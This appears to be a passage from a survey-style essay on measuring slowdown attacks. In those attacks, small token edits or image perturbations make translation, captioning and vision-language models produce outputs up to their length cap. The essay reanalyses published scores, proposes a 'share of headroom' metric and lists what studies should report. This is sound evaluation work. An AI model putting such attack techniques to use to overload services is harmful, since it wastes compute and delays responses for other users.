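The highest captioning score was 483.86%, on the model with the ResNeXt encoder. Captions were capped at 60 tokens, so this model's normal captions averaged at most 60 / 5.8386, or about 10.3 tokens. If every attacked caption reached the cap, 10.3 is the actual average.

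Chen and colleagues got identical scores at three settings of the weight λ, which suggests that the captions reached the cap, but there is another possible explanation. λ probably weighted the penalty on large image changes, so if every change stayed within the limit, its value couldn't have affected the scores. On the GoogLeNet captioner, the L-infinity attack also scored 271.19% at two settings, although the L2 attack reached 481% on that model, so scores can match even when not all captions reach the cap.

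Comparing those two captioners gives better evidence that the captions reached the cap. Both were trained on Flickr8k, and their best scores were 483.86% and 481.32%. If all the captions reached the cap, the normal lengths were 10.28 and 10.32 tokens. Two models trained on the same captions could easily have such similar normal lengths, but it would be a coincidence if both attacks stopped equally far short of the cap.

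In translation, T5 may have failed as completely as H-NLP, even though its score was only about a twelfth as high. T5's score levelled off at 329%, probably because every translation had reached the output length cap, while H-NLP's rose to 3,918%. T5's latency figures were also identical to two decimal places for two-token and three-token edits. Separate timings would never agree that closely, so the program must have stopped editing and reused the earlier results.

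T5's normal translations would then have averaged 47 tokens under the listed cap of 200, or 27 under the cap of 115 that its single-sentence maxima suggest. H-NLP's translations can't have averaged more than 12.7 tokens. That is a large gap for two models translating ordinary English sentences, and it may mean the samples differed.

A score that levels off doesn't prove that outputs have reached the length cap. On U-DL, the score for token edits leveled off at 642%, which would normally suggest that every translation had reached the 200-token cap, but structure edits on the same model reached 703%. Either the two tests used different sentences, or something other than the cap kept the token-edit score from rising further.

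### The share of headroom used

A fairer measure for comparing models is the part of the available room that the attack filled:

share of headroom used = (A − n) / (C − n)

This share equals I-Loops divided by its highest possible value. It is 0% if the output length stays the same, 100% if every output reaches the cap, and negative if the attack shortens the output.

The published lengths are enough to compute it for several vision-language models. The first four rows come from Gao and colleagues' test of Verbose Images, and the last two from Xing and colleagues' ChronoPatch:

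| Model | Normal tokens | Attacked tokens | Cap | Increase | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 | 319 | 512 | 3,080% | 62% |
| BLIP-2 | 9 | 227 | 512 | 2,420% | 43% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 321 | 512 | 613% | 59% |
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 140 | 512 | 119% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 404 | 938 | 1,024 | 133% | 86% |
| InternVL3-8B | 244 | 1,022 | 1,024 | 319% | nearly 100% |

BLIP's percentage increase is five times MiniGPT-4's, but the attack filled about the same share of the available length on both. InstructBLIP and Qwen3-VL-8B have similar increases but very different shares. InstructBLIP's answers mostly stayed short, whereas Qwen3-VL-8B's nearly reached the cap.

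Changing the cap also affects the share much less than the percentage increase. Raising BLIP-2's cap from 128 to 1,024 tokens multiplied the percentage increase by more than seven but lowered the share only from 45% to 40%.

Without the output lengths, it is still possible to set an upper limit on the share. The highest possible I-Loops score must be at least as high as the best average that any attack achieved on the same inputs. Dividing a score by that best average therefore gives the most headroom the attack can have used:

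| Model and attack | I-Loops | Best average on the model | Share of headroom, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-NLP, one token edit | 2,698% | 3,918% | 69% |
| T5, one token edit | 307% | 329% | 93% |
| ResNeXt captioner, L-infinity | 354% | 484% | 73% |
| ResNet captioner, L-infinity | 115% | 410% | 28% |

If T5's highest average I-Loops score was the maximum it could reach, a one-token edit caused 93% of the possible increase. The same kind of edit caused at most 69% of the possible increase for H-NLP, although H-NLP's I-Loops score was almost nine times as high. This comparison assumes that all the attacks on a given model used the same inputs.

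AllenAI's translator looks resistant by either measure. Editing one token lengthened its translations by 25%. That increase used only 2% to 6% of its headroom if its normal translations averaged between 15 and 40 tokens.

### What the share leaves out

The share of headroom used does not measure how much computation the attack wastes, and it favours models with high caps. Suppose two translators normally write 12 tokens. One has a cap of 50, and an attack pushes every output to that cap. The other has a cap of 5,000, and its attacked outputs average 2,000 tokens. The attack uses 100% of the first model's headroom and 40% of the second's, but it wastes 38 tokens per sentence on the first and 1,988 on the second. An engineer could improve a model's score by raising the cap, which would make the service easier to overload.

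The share therefore shows how well a model stops by itself, and the number of extra tokens shows how much extra work the failure causes. Wang and colleagues don't give a length cap for VLMInferSlow, so nobody can compute the share for their results.

### From decoder calls to seconds

Even two models with the same increase in decoder calls can slow down by different amounts. Dividing I-Latency by I-Loops makes the difference visible:

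| Model and attack | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt captioner, L2 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GoogLeNet captioner, L2 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| H-NLP, one token edit | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| T5, one token edit | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| LaMini-GPT, one token edit | 6.89 | 5.71 |

Under the straight-line cost model, this ratio is the share of normal running time spent on decoding. The ResNeXt captioner would spend 41% of its CPU time on decoding and the rest on encoding the image. With normal captions of 10.3 tokens, encoding an image takes as long as about 15 decoder calls on the CPU and about 7 on the GPU. For H-NLP on the GPU, with normal translations of 12.7 tokens, encoding a sentence takes as long as about 5 decoder calls.

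Making the output six times as long, an I-Loops score of 500%, would therefore raise GPU latency by about 300% on the captioner and almost 500% on T5. The captioner's lower figure comes from its slower encoder and doesn't mean it is better at stopping. A faster encoder would raise the captioner's I-Latency even though every caption would arrive sooner.

H-NLP's CPU ratio of 1.17 can't be a share because it is greater than 1, so the straight line doesn't fit that result. The attacked translations took 32.5 times as long and used 28 times as many decoder calls. Even if encoding took no time, their average decoder call must have been 16% slower, perhaps because later steps take longer than early ones.

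LaMini-GPT's ratio is too high for that explanation, probably because its I-Loops score includes the prompt as well as the new text. If latency rose in proportion to the new text and every attacked output reached the 200-token cap, the scores after two edits fit a prompt of about 35 tokens and a normal continuation of 6 or 7. The new text would then have grown by more than 2,000%, compared with the reported 380%. A ratio far above 1 is a warning that the scores may measure different things in two papers, or for two models in one paper.

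The ratios are only approximate, since the ResNeXt captioner's CPU ratio is 0.41 under the L2 attack and 0.57 under the L-infinity attack.

### One word and a few thousand pixels

No number of changed pixels is equivalent to one edited word. The attacker has far more possible inputs to choose from when editing an image. Replacing one token of a 12-token sentence allows about 780,000 different inputs with H-NLP's 65,001-token vocabulary, while changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by up to 8 brightness levels allows a number of inputs about 185,000 digits long. But people may notice the single word at once and miss all the pixel changes.

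Limits on input changes aren't always comparable between images either. Wang and colleagues allowed an L2 distance of 64 for every captioner, but BLIP received images of 384 by 384 pixels and the other three received 224 by 224. If the change is spread evenly across the image, this limit allows about 0.10 per value on BLIP and 0.16 on the others.

One alternative is to compare another network's representations of the original and altered inputs. Wang and colleagues pass both images through CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers, and compute 1 minus the cosine similarity of the lists. On the Flamingo-style model, VLMInferSlow's images scored 0.03, Gaussian noise 0.20 and JPEG compression 0.43. JPEG files usually look much like their originals, so unless the compression was very heavy, this score is a poor substitute for human judgement. A text network could produce the same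 kind of score for edited sentences, but there is no reason to think 0.03 would mean the same thing for text as for images.

Asking people would be more informative. Researchers could show participants altered sentences and images mixed with untouched ones, record how often they notice a change, and compare tasks at the same detection rate. None of the main translation and captioning papers did this.

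### How hard the attacker searched

Gu and colleagues reserve the term "worst case" for a maximum established by proof or exhaustive search, because most studies find only some of the inputs that require a lot of computation. A high slowdown score proves that a model can fail, but a low one may only mean that the search was too short or badly suited to the model.

Search budgets are hard to compare across tasks because the translation papers report seconds per edit, measured on different GPUs, while the captioning papers report numbers of steps. Wang and colleagues found that captions grew longer with more steps and with a looser limit on the image change, so a single score applies only to the step count and limit used to measure it.

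Counting queries doesn't fully solve this, because some queries take far more compute than others. Suppose a search tests 500 edited sentences. If every translation has 12 tokens, the search uses 6,000 decoder calls. If half of them instead run to a cap of 512 tokens, it uses 131,000. For black-box searches, a better measure of effort would be the total number of decoder calls, including those spent on failed candidates. For gradient searches, the measure would also need to include the compute used to calculate gradients.

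### Averages and extreme cases

A few extreme outputs can account for a large average increase. FairSeq's average increase of 42% after one black-box token edit could come from about 5% of sentences growing by the maximum of 770% while the rest stayed the same. The share of headroom has the same weakness, since BLIP-2's 43% could mean that 43% of the captions reached the cap and the others didn't change.

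Which measure matters most depends on whether the slowdown is accidental or deliberate. For typing errors, the average slowdown over ordinary sentences shows how much extra load to expect. For attacks, the extreme cases matter more. The proportion of outputs that reach the length cap is useful for both and easy to count.

### Machines and meters

The papers used different hardware. Chen and colleagues used an Nvidia 1080 Ti, Feng and colleagues an A4500 for the newer tests, and Wang and colleagues an RTX 3090. Processing requests in batches can spread one user's delay to other users, but most studies don't test how batching changes the slowdown.

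Energy figures also depend on the machine, or on how the researchers measured them. One white-box token edit raised H-NLP's GPU latency by 1,954% and its GPU energy by 1,533%. One black-box token edit, which Feng and colleagues apparently measured on the newer GPU, raised latency by 1,969% and energy by 1,966%. These figures imply that average power during the long translations fell by about 20% in the first case but stayed constant in the second.

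*DRAINCODE* (2026), a paper on attacks that make code-writing models add unnecessary code, acknowledges that its energy readings leave out the power used by the CPU and the rest of the system. The readings come from NVML, Nvidia's monitoring interface. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times, whereas Feng and colleagues averaged three runs.

Rounding can distort measured latency changes when outputs are short. Several of Wang and colleagues' latency changes for Florence-2 on MS-COCO are 3.03%, −6.06%, 18.18% and 42.42%, all multiples of 1/33. We would expect this pattern if a normal caption took 0.33 seconds and the researchers rounded times to a hundredth of a second. A change of less than about 1.5% would then round to zero.

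An increase in latency also doesn't show whether the system around the model fails. Gu and colleagues point out that this depends partly on how much spare time the system has and what it does with a late answer. If the user can wait 2 seconds, a translation that normally takes 0.28 seconds can slow down sixfold and still arrive in time, but a caption that normally takes 1.5 seconds will be late after a 40% slowdown.

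### What a study should report

Most of these problems would disappear if researchers published a few more numbers. Fu and colleagues already give token counts, joules and seconds, and compare their attack with random noise of the same permitted size. A study that others can compare with their own work should include:

- **Lengths:** the normal and attacked lengths in tokens, the length cap, the decoding method, and whether the count includes the prompt and EOS.
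- **Spread:** the median, the 99th percentile and the proportion of outputs that reached the cap, with and without the attack.
- **Running time:** the time for encoding and for each decoder call, with the hardware, the batch size and the number of repeated runs.
- **Energy:** joules per request, and which parts of the machine the meter covered.
- **Search:** the attacker's access to the model, the total decoder calls and gradient steps, and a random search with the same budget.
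- **Visibility:** the size of the change, and how often people noticed it.

With the lengths and the cap, readers can work out I-Loops, the extra tokens and the share of headroom for themselves.

### Tests that cover several tasks

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to test translation, captioning and speech recognition under one protocol. Gu and colleagues still list standardised evaluation as an open challenge in their September 2026 survey. They say results in the field are often incomparable because some papers report multiples of normal latency, while others report milliseconds, arithmetic operations, joules, tokens, frames per second or collision rates.

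The closest existing test is LLMEffiChecker, which applied the same three types of edit to translation, sentence completion and code generation. Its results are hard to compare across tasks because the listed length caps ranged from 200 to 512, some of the caps don't match the results, and the decoder-only models' scores probably include the prompt. VLMInferSlow tested several captioners on the same GPU and the same two image collections, so its results are easier to compare with each other, but it covers only captioning.

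A shared protocol could remove the effect of the cap by setting it at a fixed multiple of each model's normal output length. If the multiple were ten, the ResNeXt captioner would have a cap of about 103 tokens. Whisper normally outputs about 23 tokens for a LibriSpeech recording, so its cap would be about 230. The highest possible I-Loops score would then be 900% for every model, and a score of 450% would always mean that the attack had achieved half the maximum possible increase. Researchers would still need to repeat the test with each model's usual cap, because attackers would face that cap in practice.
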